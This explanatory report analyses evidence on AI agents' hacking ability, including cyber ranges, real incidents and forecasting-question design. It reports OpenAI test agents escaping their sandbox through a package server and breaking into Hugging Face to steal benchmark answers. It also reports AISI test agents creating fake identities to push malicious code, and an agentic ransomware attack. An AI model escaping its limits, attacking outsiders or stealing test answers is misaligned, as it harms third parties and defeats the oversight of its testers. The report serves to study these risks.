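On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an AI agent system had driven an intrusion into its network "end to end". The company did not know whose system it was. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible.

The models had been taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit software flaws. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally block hacking and given the models no direct internet access. They could only download software packages through an internal server. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that server and used it to reach the internet. They then guessed that Hugging Face might store the solutions to the test.

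The agents broke in using both flaws in Hugging Face's systems and login details that its users had accidentally exposed online. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, they went from running commands in one part of the network to having administrator access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. They copied the private test data they were seeking.

No human performed any stage of the intrusion. OpenAI's staff had set a hacking task, but they did not choose Hugging Face as a target and did not realize their models were behind the attack until 20 July, a week after it ended. The agents also started outside Hugging Face's network, which in that respect makes the intrusion stronger evidence than the results on Zero Energy, where a router error let the models bypass the outer layer.

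However, the intrusion is not equivalent to a single run on a range. Many agents worked on separate test tasks and shared passwords and methods through an improvised message board. Their success shows what a group of agents could do over several days, with a computing budget that may have been far larger than a range test allows.

In July, OpenAI cited AISI's range results for models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and wrote that the incident "implies these theoretical capabilities do apply in real-world settings". Its later technical report makes the link between the range results and the incident look weaker. An internal research model, trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, did most of the damage. One Sol agent reproduced an attack that had already worked and ran commands on a Hugging Face server, but the network blocked its attempts at broader access. This is more consistent with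 Sol's failure on Zero Energy than with Sol being able to carry out the whole intrusion.

#### Hugging Face's defences

Hugging Face had monitoring tools and a security team. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of Hugging Face's own investigation, explains that several tools raised alerts during the attack, but the system gave them too low a priority and nobody connected them in time. The busiest day, with 44% of the recorded actions, was a Saturday. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week.

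The security team detected the attack and cut off the agents' access on 13 July, but the agents already had the data. The case resembles CISA's exercise at the government organisation, where the tools also detected an intruder but the staff did not act on the alerts. An undefended range is a reasonable model of such a company until someone responds.

The agents were not especially quiet either. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, an average of nearly three a minute. Most of them failed, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). Hugging Face's monitoring didn't stop the agents quickly after these failures, so they could keep trying, as agents can on The Last Ones.

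OpenAI's technical report concludes that agents can attack "hardened production environments". noze puts more weight on three ordinary mistakes that turned a limited break-in into a serious one, including an account with far too many rights. The target was not easy, since the agents exploited previously unknown flaws as well as careless settings, but a network with those mistakes is hard to call hardened. The intrusion is strong evidence that agents can break into a typical technology company, and weaker evidence that they can break into the best-defended ones.

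When Hugging Face staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack commands. Forlini identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The team switched to the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines. Ranges with AI defenders tend to leave out this difficulty. A range that gives its defenders a model without safeguards may therefore overstate how well a company could defend itself with an ordinary account.

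This is the best corroborated of the real attacks, because the victim and the operator of the models investigated it separately and found the same stolen login details. OpenAI also hired the security company CrowdStrike to check its main findings, and two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR has called for independent investigations of such incidents.

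However, the intrusion did not measure uplift, because there was no human attacker to help, and OpenAI never released the model that carried out most of it.

### A ransomware attack with a human behind it

*JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes a "fully automated" extortion campaign from late June 2026. Clark directs threat research at Sysdig, which sells security software. An agent entered a server through a published flaw, searched it for passwords and then attacked a separate production database. It encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals and left a ransom note.

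Sysdig has good evidence that a language model wrote the commands. Comments in the code explained why the agent had chosen each target, which people rarely do in commands they will use only once. When a login failed, the agent worked out the cause and sent a multi-step fix within 31 seconds. It sent more than 600 purposeful commands.

The evidence that no human took part is much weaker. CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware* quotes Clark as saying that a person chose the victim, set up the operation and provided the servers behind it. The agent also logged in to the database with an administrator's password that Sysdig never saw it steal. CyberScoop takes this as a sign that a person had obtained the password in an earlier break-in, but Clark's own post does not identify its origin.

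That password matters more than the rest of the set-up because, if a person supplied it, someone else had already done the hardest part of reaching the database, and the agent's work there in effect started from an assumed breach. Sysdig has not established that the agent completed the attack from outside, which the definition of end-to-end success used for ranges requires.

The defences were also poor. The database accepted administrator logins from the internet, and the agent tried to exploit old, published weaknesses in the software next to it. The first server may have been a decoy, since Clark mentions text planted there for an intruder to read. If so, Sysdig deliberately made that server easy to enter, as the builders of a range do when they plant a weakness, and the break-in would be little evidence of how companies protect their own servers.

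This agent would get full marks on a range test that scored encryption of the database, but the extortion may have earned nothing. The agent never saved the encryption key, so the victim lost the records and could not have recovered them even by paying. The payment address appears as an example in Bitcoin documentation, and Clark could not tell whether the model had chosen it on its own or the attacker controlled that account.

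Clark concluded that ransomware attacks now require only the skill needed to run an agent. That goes too far for this case, because a person seems to have prepared so much of it, but it is plausible for attacks on neglected systems like these. None of the techniques was new, and a model that can finish The Last Ones has probably mastered harder techniques.

### A test on AISI's own platform

An organisation can also design a test in which it authorises an attack on its own real systems. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise on a staging copy of its research platform. The copy had the same settings and monitoring as the version AISI's researchers use, but no real data.

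One model found that an ordinary user could reach other users' work and data by combining five independent steps. Finding this cost less than £150 in tokens, and the whole project cost less than £1,000. AISI's engineers had not known about the weakness and thought a routine review would probably have missed it. Nobody had planted this path, so the result supports the Zero Energy finding that models can discover routes their targets' designers overlooked. It also extends the finding to cloud systems, which Zero Energy did not include.

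The agent began with a researcher's normal access to a virtual machine, so AISI did not test whether it could break in from outside. People built the test, set the goal and checked the results. In one version, a security researcher directed the model and approved every action, while in another, an agent worked alone. Both methods found the same weakness, which suggests that human direction wasn't essential.

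A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity, while a more advanced one flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to take on other accounts' permissions. The agent faced no active defender, and AISI reported only what the tools detected, not how well staff could respond.

A third method, asking a model to review the platform's source code, produced the most reports of serious flaws but also the most false alarms. It took the most human time because experienced engineers had to sort through the reports. Claude's operators in the espionage campaign faced a similar problem. Token costs don't include this work, so an attacker or defender would have to pay for checking false alarms on top of the £150 spent running the model to find the weakness.

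### When a range test reaches real people

In July 2026, AISI stopped a range test because agents were acting against people outside it. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models attempted two ranges. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to press for its approval. A human maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of harm.

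AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. This made the test more realistic, but AISI's permission to attack its own range did not extend to anyone else's systems, just as OpenAI's permission to run its own test did not extend to Hugging Face's systems. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, asked why prosecutors were not charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and compared the intrusion to the Morris worm, an earlier experiment that escaped its creator's control. OpenAI's obvious defence would be that it did not intend the access.

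The simplest precaution is to cut off internet access, as AISI did for Zero Energy, though this makes the test less realistic. A possible compromise is to let agents reach only an approved server that supplies tools, but in OpenAI's case the agents got out through that server. Testers who use one have to assume that agents will attack it.

They also need to watch the runs as they happen. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped the runs within an hour. OpenAI had a better opportunity to intervene on 27 June, when an alert led its staff to agents that were misusing the package server during ExploitGym, but they decided that the run did not need to stop.

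#### Tasks that seem to have no permitted solution

The task was partly to blame in some of AISI's runs, where a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the range without going beyond the intended scope. To an agent trained to keep trying, an unintended route then looks like the only one. But some agents went outside the range even with correct instructions.

OpenAI found a similar pattern in ExploitGym. No model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and some of those may be impossible. They made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one:

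(0.93 ÷ 198) / (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

Ranges without a planted path need the strictest isolation, because a model that finds no permitted solution has more reason to look outside the range.

Unintended routes also make the scores unreliable, as happened when one model reused another's progress in RAND's retest. In AISI's test, later agents found and used accounts and material that an earlier one had left on the internet, so the runs were not independent. Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs it attempted (21%), which made up nine of the ten runs with such actions across all models. Because of the shared material, 21% can't be treated as the model's normal rate, and the usual formula for a margin of error would not apply.

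### Incidents and ranges as evidence

The main advantage of a real incident is that nobody designed the target to suit a test. One well-documented case is enough to refute the claim that AI agents can't break into a working company from outside, and no result on an AISI range has refuted that claim. Incidents are much less useful for estimating a success rate.

| Case | Attempts | Successes | Who attests it |
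|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign | About 30 targets | "A handful" | Anthropic |
| Hugging Face intrusion | Many agents against one company | 1 | Hugging Face and OpenAI |
| Ransomware attack | Unknown | 1 | Sysdig |
| AISI's staging platform | Not published | At least 1 | AISI |
| GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy | 12 runs | 12 | AISI |

A count of breaches doesn't show how often an agent succeeds unless the number of targets is also known. If criminals used one agent against 5,000 companies and another against ten, and each agent broke into five, the public would hear of five breaches in each case, though the success rates would be 0.1% and 50%. An approximate number of targets is available only for the espionage campaign. If "a handful" means five, the group succeeded against about 17% of its targets, with human help.

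The public may not hear of all five breaches either. Victims have to notice an intrusion, recognise that AI was involved and decide to publish. They are more likely to notice noisy attacks, so reported incidents probably make AI attackers look clumsier than they are.

None of the incidents has a control group. A state-backed group might have broken into the same handful of organisations without Claude, only more slowly. The ransomware attack relied on old weaknesses that a competent criminal could have exploited by hand. Estimating uplift in either case would mean guessing what the attackers would have done without AI.

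Attribution takes time and can change. Hugging Face could tell within days that an AI agent had attacked it, but could not identify the model. Sysdig still can't see the instructions its attacker gave the agent, and the human role looked larger after Clark spoke to reporters. Anyone resolving a forecasting question about a real attack has to wait for such details and then decide whose account to accept.

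Ranges avoid most of these problems, but their targets are artificial. AISI's staging exercise suggests a way to make the target more realistic while still avoiding many of the problems. An organisation could make a fresh copy of its platform for each of 20 runs, keep the copies off the internet and count the successes. It could then give security staff from elsewhere the same starting access, half of them with the agent and half without. The result would apply to only one organisation's network, but the test would use a real design, have a known number of attempts and measure uplift.

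## Writing a forecasting question that a range result can settle

People answer a forecasting question by estimating the probability of a future event, such as an AI model completing a cyber range before a certain date. The question's resolution criteria are the written rules for deciding whether the answer is yes or no. If the criteria for a range question don't specify the starting position or the toolkit, two careful people can read the same result and give opposite answers.

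The resolution date can shift by more than a year depending on how strict the criteria are. A loose version, which accepts partial success with an expert toolkit, would have resolved yes in January 2025. A middle version, which requires full success in at least half of ten or more runs without such a toolkit, would have resolved yes in May 2026. A strict version, which also requires a start from outside the network, no planted path and a team of defenders, is still open as of December 2026.

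### Three questions people have already asked

Between November 2024 and January 2025, the website AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast AI progress during 2025. Two of the questions concerned hacking. The first was about the best score on Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level CTF tasks (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). The organisers used the task list as of August 2024, so later changes to the benchmark couldn't affect the answer.

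The prediction market site Manifold ran a matching question, *What will be the best score on Cybench by December 31st 2025?*, with detailed rules. It allowed any scaffolding that gave the AI no systematic unfair advantage over human teams. A model could have up to ten attempts at a task, since human teams can usually submit several answers. The computing could not cost more than the wages of people doing the same task to the same standard. The fastest human teams took between two minutes and 25 hours, so at $100 an hour for one person, the limit would range from about $3 to $2,500. A score could also be lowered or disqualified if the model had seen the answers in training. AI Digest's own resolution was the final source for settling the question.

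The result was 82%, while the median forecast was 62%. Epoch AI, which helped analyse the survey, suggests that some forecasters ignored the existing trend and that many expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores. The survey also gave forecasters an outdated best score of 35%, when the US government's AI institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. If forecasters had added the same 27 points to 45%, they would have predicted 72% and halved their error.

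These are good criteria for a test of separate skills, but Cybench has no company network to cross, so a model could have scored 100% on it without moving from one machine to another. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, writes that AISI moved from public CTF tasks to its own ranges because the tasks lacked realism, had limited complexity and represented monitoring poorly.

AI Digest's second question was whether OpenAI would rate any model Medium or higher for cybersecurity, before safeguards, by the end of 2025. The median forecast was 60%, and the question resolved yes within months, when OpenAI gave its Deep Research system that rating. The criteria required no particular test, scaffolding or success rate. OpenAI was the only source, so the question measured the company's judgement of its own model.

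That made the survey vulnerable to changes in OpenAI's policy. In April 2025 OpenAI replaced the framework on which the ratings were based. The cyber question had already resolved, but a similar question about persuasion became unanswerable because OpenAI dropped that category. Binksmith and colleagues expected the question about biological and other weapons to resolve as ambiguous too, because OpenAI now tracked that risk differently, but Epoch AI's later table lists it as a yes. Rules written in advance for a change of framework would have settled how to resolve it.

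The third question, RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025), concerned real damage from attacks on critical infrastructure in any of the 19 countries in the G20 before 1 July 2026. Sixty-seven people made 327 forecasts, and their final combined probability was 4%. The question resolved no.

The criteria had no rule about scaffolding, and AI did not have to carry out most of the attack. AI-written text for a deceptive email could be enough if credible reports called the attack "AI-enabled" or similar. A government, large security company or similar body had to link the attack to a state. The attack also had to cause disruption, such as an outage of at least two hours or a loss of more than $1 million, and spying alone did not count. The espionage campaign of September 2025 would therefore not have counted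 even if it had happened while the question was open, and neither would the intrusion at Hugging Face, which no state ordered.

A "no" on this question is hard to interpret because a "yes" required several things to happen together. Suppose there was a 50% chance of a sufficiently disruptive state attack, a 40% chance that such an attack made substantial use of AI, and a 20% chance that investigators would discover and report both facts in time. The probability of a "yes" would then be 4%, the same as the final forecast, even though the probability of such an AI-assisted attack would be 20%. The RAND Forecasting Initiative resolved the question on the day it closed, so investigators had no extra time to attribute an attack from late June.

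Of the three questions, the Cybench one gives a clear score, but for something far short of an intrusion. OpenAI's rating can cover intrusions but depends on the company's judgement, and the infrastructure question covers real harm but depends on who reports it. A range result can give a clear score for a whole attack if the criteria specify the conditions.

### A full question with ten conditions

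Suppose a forecasting site had opened this question on 1 January 2025:

*Will an AI system complete a simulated intrusion into a company network, under the conditions below, according to results published by 31 December 2026?*

The table gives the conditions for the middle version.

| Subject | Condition |
|---|---|
| Starting position | The AI may start with a connection to the internal network, but with no login details for it. A start from outside also counts. |
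| Planted path | The builders may plant a path to the objective, but nobody may reveal any of it to the AI. |
| Defenders | The range needs no active defenders. |
| Permitted scaffolding | The AI may have a command line, memory, public hacking tools and the chance to retry. It may not have software that plans or carries out attack steps for it, or any tool written for this range. Testers may turn off its safeguards. |
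| Human help | People may start a run and fix faults in the test equipment. They may not choose targets, suggest methods or complete any stage. |
| Budget | Each run may use up to 100 million tokens or $1,000 in model fees at public prices, whichever allows more. |
| Objective | Testers must state the objective before the first run, such as copying a database or taking administrative control. Partial success does not count. |
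| Success rate and runs | One version of one AI system must reach the objective in at least half of ten or more runs on one range. A run that stops early counts as a failure, whatever the cause. |
| Accepted reporters | The result must come from a government institute, or from an evaluator with no stake in the model or the range. The report must give the conditions and every run's outcome. It overrides news coverage. |
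| Changes and faults | The range must stay the same for all the runs. If a fault gives the AI something these conditions forbid, the affected runs do not count, but a new set on the repaired range does. The answer becomes final 30 days after publication. |

The success-rate rule refers to "one version" because a model's name can cover several systems. Yellow's headline *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, for example, does not identify the checkpoint. Pooling the model's two checkpoints would give nine successes in 20 runs, which would fail the condition.

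Counting every stopped run as a failure is harsh, but it prevents arguments over which runs stopped for legitimate technical reasons. Otherwise, testers could stop a run that was going badly and blame a technical problem. Under this rule, GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run on Zero Energy, which was interrupted, would count as a failure, and its score of 11 of 12 would still easily be enough.

The budget limits both tokens and money because testers publish different figures. AISI reported a token limit for The Last Ones, while news coverage of Zero Energy focused on cost. An attacker cares more about money than tokens, but a question that limited only money would be hard to resolve if the price of an unreleased model was secret. Manifold's rule, which compares the cost with human wages, is better in principle. For The Last Ones, it would allow about $2,000, or 20 hours of an expert's time at $100 an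 hour. But it can't be applied to Zero Energy, because AISI hasn't published an estimate of how long a person would need.

Requiring success in half of at least ten runs makes the question easy to settle, but it doesn't prove that the model's true success rate is at least half. A model that succeeds only 30% of the time would get five or more successes in ten runs about 15% of the time. If institutes tested ten such models, the chance that at least one passed would be about 80%. Requiring 20 runs would reduce each such model's chance of passing by luck to about 5%. But most of AISI's published results come from ten runs and would no longer count.

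Giving the original report priority settles conflicts like the one over whether GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones two or three times. The 30-day wait gives testers time to correct mistakes.

### Loose, middle and strict versions

The three versions share the same headline and differ in these conditions.

| Condition | Loose | Middle | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | Any | Inside, with no login details | Outside |
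| Planted path | Allowed | Allowed | Not allowed |
| Defenders | Not needed | Not needed | A team that responds |
| Scaffolding | Expert toolkit allowed | General tools only | General tools only |
| Objective | One of several goals is enough | Full objective | Full objective |
| Success rate | One run is enough | Half of ten or more runs | Half of ten or more runs |
| Accepted reporters | Developers and universities too | Governments and independent evaluators | Governments and independent evaluators |

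The loose version is useful for predicting when a criminal with a good toolkit could start using AI, but it is a poor measure of what a model can do alone.

In the strict version, the defenders could be people or AI systems. The rules have to stop either from winning by making every server unreachable, as some AI defenders did in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*. A reasonable rule would require ordinary services to stay available for at least 95% of each run. The defenders also should not know when the attack will start, since real security staff don't.

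The builders would have to state that they planted no path in the network, as AISI did in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*. The strict version leaves out the word "hardened", which OpenAI uses in both of its conditions for a Critical rating, because forecasters could argue indefinitely about whether a network with one protection turned off was hardened. They can check much more easily whether anyone planted a path or responded to an alert.

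### When each version would have resolved

The table applies the three versions to the main cases, in order of publication. "Yes" means the result meets the conditions, and each version resolves on the date of the first "yes" in its column.

| Case | Published | Loose | Middle | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models with Incalmo on MHBench | January 2025 | **Yes, resolves** | No, expert toolkit | No |
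| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a command line on the Equifax replica | January 2026 | Yes | No, 2 of 5 runs | No |
| Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones | April 2026 | Yes | No, 3 of 10 runs | No |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* | April 2026 | Yes | No, too few runs | No, too few runs |
| Newer Mythos Preview checkpoint on The Last Ones | May 2026 | Yes | **Yes, resolves**, 6 of 10 runs | No, inside start, planted path and no defenders |
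| GPT-5.5 on AgentCyberRange | June 2026 | Yes | No, three runs per range | No, planted paths |
| OpenAI models at Hugging Face | July 2026 | No, not a range | No, not a range | No, not a range |
| GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy | 1 December 2026 | Yes | Yes, 12 of 12 runs | No, effectively an inside start and no response team |

The loose version of the question would have resolved as soon as Singer's team published its results. Almost any multi-stage test since then would also have resolved it, so the question would not have helped anyone track progress after its first month.

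The middle version resolves 16 months later. A different success threshold would shift that date by only a few months. A threshold of seven successes in ten runs would have been met by August 2026, when one publicly released model had reached that rate on The Last Ones. A threshold of nine in ten would have been met on 1 December, with the perfect scores on Zero Energy.

Zero Energy meets the middle version's conditions despite the router error, because that version lets the models start inside the network, but the error does break the strict version's rule that they start outside. The rule about faults therefore excludes a result only if the fault gave the AI something that version of the question forbids. Excluding every result from an imperfect range would have discarded a sound answer to the middle version.

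AISI's budget figures are also enough to settle the question. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168, so at least six of its 12 runs cost no more than that. At least half the runs would therefore count, even if the others had gone over both limits.

The Hugging Face intrusion comes closest to the strict version in some respects, since it began outside the network, had no planted path and faced a security team. But a single event can't establish a success rate. A separate question about real intrusions could include it, using attribution rules like those of the RAND Forecasting Initiative.

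### What an open strict question means

The strict version will resolve no at the end of December 2026 unless someone publishes a qualifying test first. That would be weak evidence that AI can't pass, because nobody seems to have run the test. The probability of a yes is:

chance that someone publishes a qualifying test × chance that a model passes it

If forecasters think there is a 20% chance of a test and a 50% chance that a model would pass it, they should answer 10%. A reader who sees only the 10% might conclude that the forecasters doubt the models' ability, when they mainly doubt that an institute will pay for ten long sessions with defenders.

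The best solution is to ask separately whether an accepted reporter will publish a strict test by the deadline and whether a model will pass it. The second question would be cancelled if no test appears, so forecasters' answers to it would be about capability alone.

The evidence on that second question is mixed. The Astra models found routes through Zero Energy that nobody had planted. But Irregular found almost no improvement in evasion over GPT-5.6 Sol, and evasion matters far more when someone is monitoring the network.

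The strict version adds three conditions to the middle one, so if only the middle version resolved yes, we would not know which condition stopped the models. Adding the conditions one at a time would be more informative. A middle version with no planted path would have resolved yes on 1 December 2026 because of Zero Energy. If the question also required the models to start from outside, it would still be open, but AISI's planned test from two starting positions could settle it. A response team could then be added as the last condition.

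### AgentCyberRange, a range that anyone can run

All of this relies heavily on AISI, which owns The Last Ones, Cooling Tower and Zero Energy, decides which models to test on them and chooses when to publish. Outsiders can't repeat its runs. In June 2026, researchers at Fudan University released an alternative that anyone can download. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes eight ranges with 156 machines in total, along with software for running models on them and checking the results. A separate part of the benchmark tests attacks on 15 web applications.

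Each range has 15 to 23 machines in three to seven subnets. Of the 156 machines across all the ranges, only 43 are on an intended route of attack, and the other 113 are decoys or supporting services. The AI starts outside the network, knowing only the address of one or more entry points. It has to break in there, then use each captured machine to reach others that it couldn't contact directly. Some machines restart from time to time, so the AI loses its access unless it has set up a way back in. Some ranges have antivirus software, and a few have an AI defender that reacts to repeated failed logins or noisy scans.

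The AI leaves a small marker file on each machine it captures, and the software checks for that file. If the task requires administrator rights, the file must be in a protected folder. A marker doesn't count if the AI put it there by tampering with the system that hosts the range.

Liu and colleagues gave six combinations of model and agent software three attempts at each range, each limited to 500 steps or two hours. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, running in the company's Codex software, did best by far. Claude Opus 4.7 came second, with an average of 15%. The table gives GPT-5.5's scores, which are shares of the machines that counted, not of ranges completed.

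| Information given to the AI | Average of three attempts | Captured in at least one of three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Entry points only | 31.7% | 43.9% |
| Entry points, network layout and weaknesses | 46.3% | 68.3% |

A question that specified only "GPT-5.5's score on AgentCyberRange" could therefore resolve at anything from 32% to 68%. A condition that the AI not be told about the route, like the one in the model question, rules out the second row. The question would also have to specify the average to rule out the last column.

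The agents failed in ways similar to earlier models on MHBench. They wasted steps on machines with no weakness, and after capturing an internal wiki they did not search it thoroughly for passwords to other systems. They also set off decoys meant to expose intruders. On one range, GPT-5.5 got through two barriers between subnets and gained administrator rights on two machines, but never completed the route. Attempts at the same range could go very differently. In one, the model tried a standard tool against a service and failed, while in another it wrote its own exploit and succeeded.

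Three attempts are too few to settle the middle version, but the ranges are public, so anyone could run the other seven attempts. At GPT-5.5's average of 85 minutes per attempt, ten attempts at each of the eight ranges would take about 113 hours of running time, and a tester could run many of them at once.

#### What outsiders can check

When a range's files are public, outsiders can look for mistakes. For example, the percentages in the results fit a total of 41 machines (13 out of 41 is 31.7%), but the description of the ranges lists 43 on the routes of attack. There may be a good reason for the difference, and anyone with the files can look for it. Nobody outside AISI could have found the router error on Zero Energy this way, because that range is private. AISI deserves credit for publishing the error, but a forecasting question that uses a private range depends on the owner to report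 embarrassing faults.

The main weakness of an open range is that models can learn the answers. AgentCyberRange's files are on GitHub and Hugging Face, so web data collected after June 2026 may include descriptions of the intended routes, and any model trained on that data could have learned them. Developers could also practise on the ranges before announcing a score. A question could count only models whose training data ended before the range's release, but within a year or so that rule would exclude every leading model.

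Outside testers also have to use the models that companies sell. Liu and colleagues excluded 12 attempts by Claude Opus 4.7 because the model refused to continue for safety reasons. If they had counted those attempts as failures, the score would have reflected the safeguards as well as the model's skill. Developers give AISI special access, so it can test models with safeguards disabled and sometimes before release.

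The ranges also test different kinds of attack. Liu and colleagues did not include attacks on cloud accounts or on Windows domains, the account systems at the centre of Zero Energy. A model could therefore do well on one institution's range and badly on the other's without either result being wrong.

| | AISI's private ranges | AgentCyberRange |
|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders repeat the runs? | No | Yes |
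| Could a model have learned the route in training? | Unlikely | Increasingly likely |
| Can testers turn off safeguards? | Yes, with the developer's help | Usually not |
| Who can find faults? | AISI and its partners | Anyone |
| Typical limit | 100 million tokens on The Last Ones | 500 steps or two hours |

A private range is the better source for a question about the most capable models, mainly because a leaked answer can invalidate a result without anyone noticing. But the question shouldn't depend on results that only one institute has checked. AISI could let CAISI repeat some of the runs, since the two already conduct joint assessments. It could also publish old ranges once models complete them easily, and The Last Ones is close to that point. Outsiders could then check how AISI builds and scores its tests without revealing the ones in current use.

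A question should name several sources whose reports can settle it, because organisations close or change their plans. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, for example, ended after its infrastructure question resolved, and its site is now a read-only archive.

### From a capability result to an estimate of harm

Even a yes to the strict version of the question would not show how much damage AI will do. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI, tries to connect AI capability to damage for worms, which are programs that copy themselves from computer to computer. It covers worms that damage data, like WannaCry and NotPetya, which spread around the world in 2017.

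Its researchers first looked for the hardest part of making such a worm. They concluded that it was an "elite exploit", meaning one that works against widely used software, gives the attacker extensive control from a distance and needs no action by the victim. They then divided the risk into three parts: how many attackers are capable, how many are willing, and how much damage an attack does. In simplified form:

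extra harm per year = newly capable attackers × share who attack each year × average damage per attack

Suppose there are 1,000 moderately skilled groups and AI lets a quarter of them make elite exploits. If 1% of those 250 groups release a worm in a given year, and each worm does $1 billion of damage, the expected extra harm is $2.5 billion a year. If only 0.1% do, it is $250 million. A cyber test can improve the estimate of how many groups gain the ability, but the same proportional error in the share that release a worm changes the result just as much.

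The researchers based their estimates on past worms and a small survey of security experts and successful forecasters. They concluded that if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to make elite exploits, the extra damage would plausibly reach billions of dollars a year. Survey respondents considered what would happen in 2026 if this ability became widely available. Under that assumption, the median estimate of the chance of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more in damage roughly tripled, and median expected damage for the year rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions.

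A twofold rise means AI accounts for half of the new total, and a fivefold rise means it accounts for four-fifths. The respondents therefore thought worms would be a serious danger even without AI, and AI could become the main cause of the damage. The researchers stress that the sample was small, the evidence patchy and the uncertainty high. People's answers about an imagined capability may also poorly predict what happens once it exists, as the Cybench forecasts poorly predicted a simple test score.

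Taking over Zero Energy required skill at moving through one company's network, whereas a worm needs an exploit that works on thousands of networks without anyone directing it. Passing or failing the strict version therefore doesn't settle whether a model can make an elite exploit, which the study chose as its bottleneck. The browser and operating-system attacks that led OpenAI to rate GPT-6 Astra Critical are closer to such an exploit, but neither clearly qualifies, because a browser attack normally needs someone to open a web page and the operating-system attack began with an ordinary user's access.

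Estimating the harm from intrusions into single companies would require its own figures for how many attackers gain the ability (which depends on uplift), how many of them attack, how many companies are as weakly defended as the range, and how much a successful intrusion costs the victim.

Each of these can be a separate forecasting question with its own source. A range can settle whether a model completes the intrusion, and a trial with a control group can settle how many novices could use it. Surveys of companies' defences, insurers' records and police reports could help answer the rest, although none will give as clear an answer as a range score. Forecasters who disagree about the total could then see whether they disagree about the model, the attackers or the victims.
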